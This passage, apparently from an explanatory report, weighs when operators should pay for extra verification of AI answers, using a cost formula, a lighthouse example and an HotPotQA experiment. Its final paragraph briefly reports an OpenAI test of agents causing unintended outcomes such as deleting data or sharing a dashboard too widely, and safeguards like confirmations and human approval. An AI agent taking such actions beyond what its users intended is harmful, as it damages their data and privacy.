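The cost of mistakes gives operators a reason to check more. If a check raises the chance of a right answer by d and a wrong answer costs L, the check is worth paying for when it costs less than dL. In the earlier lighthouse example, a 7,000-token check made the stated number of keepers about two percentage points more likely to be right. At $8 per million tokens, that check costs 5.6 cents the first time the model reads its text. It is worth paying for if a wrong number would cost more than about $2.80, assuming the added text doesn't harm the rest of the answer.

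Even expensive checks can pass this test. In Simhadri's HotPotQA experiment, each additional right answer took 490,000 extra tokens, which would cost about $3.90 at the same price if all of them were uncached input. That is too much for a trivia question but very little for a figure in a contract. However, the operator pays for the check, while the user may be harmed by the error, so an operator who considers only its own costs may check less than its users would want.

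Developers do offer extra checks for actions that could cause serious harm. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra for business use, it described a test of unintended outcomes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better with additional confirmation requests and automatic review of actions. OpenAI's products can also require a person's approval before a consequential action. These safeguards cover an agent's actions, so they wouldn't catch a wrong number in the lighthouse answer.
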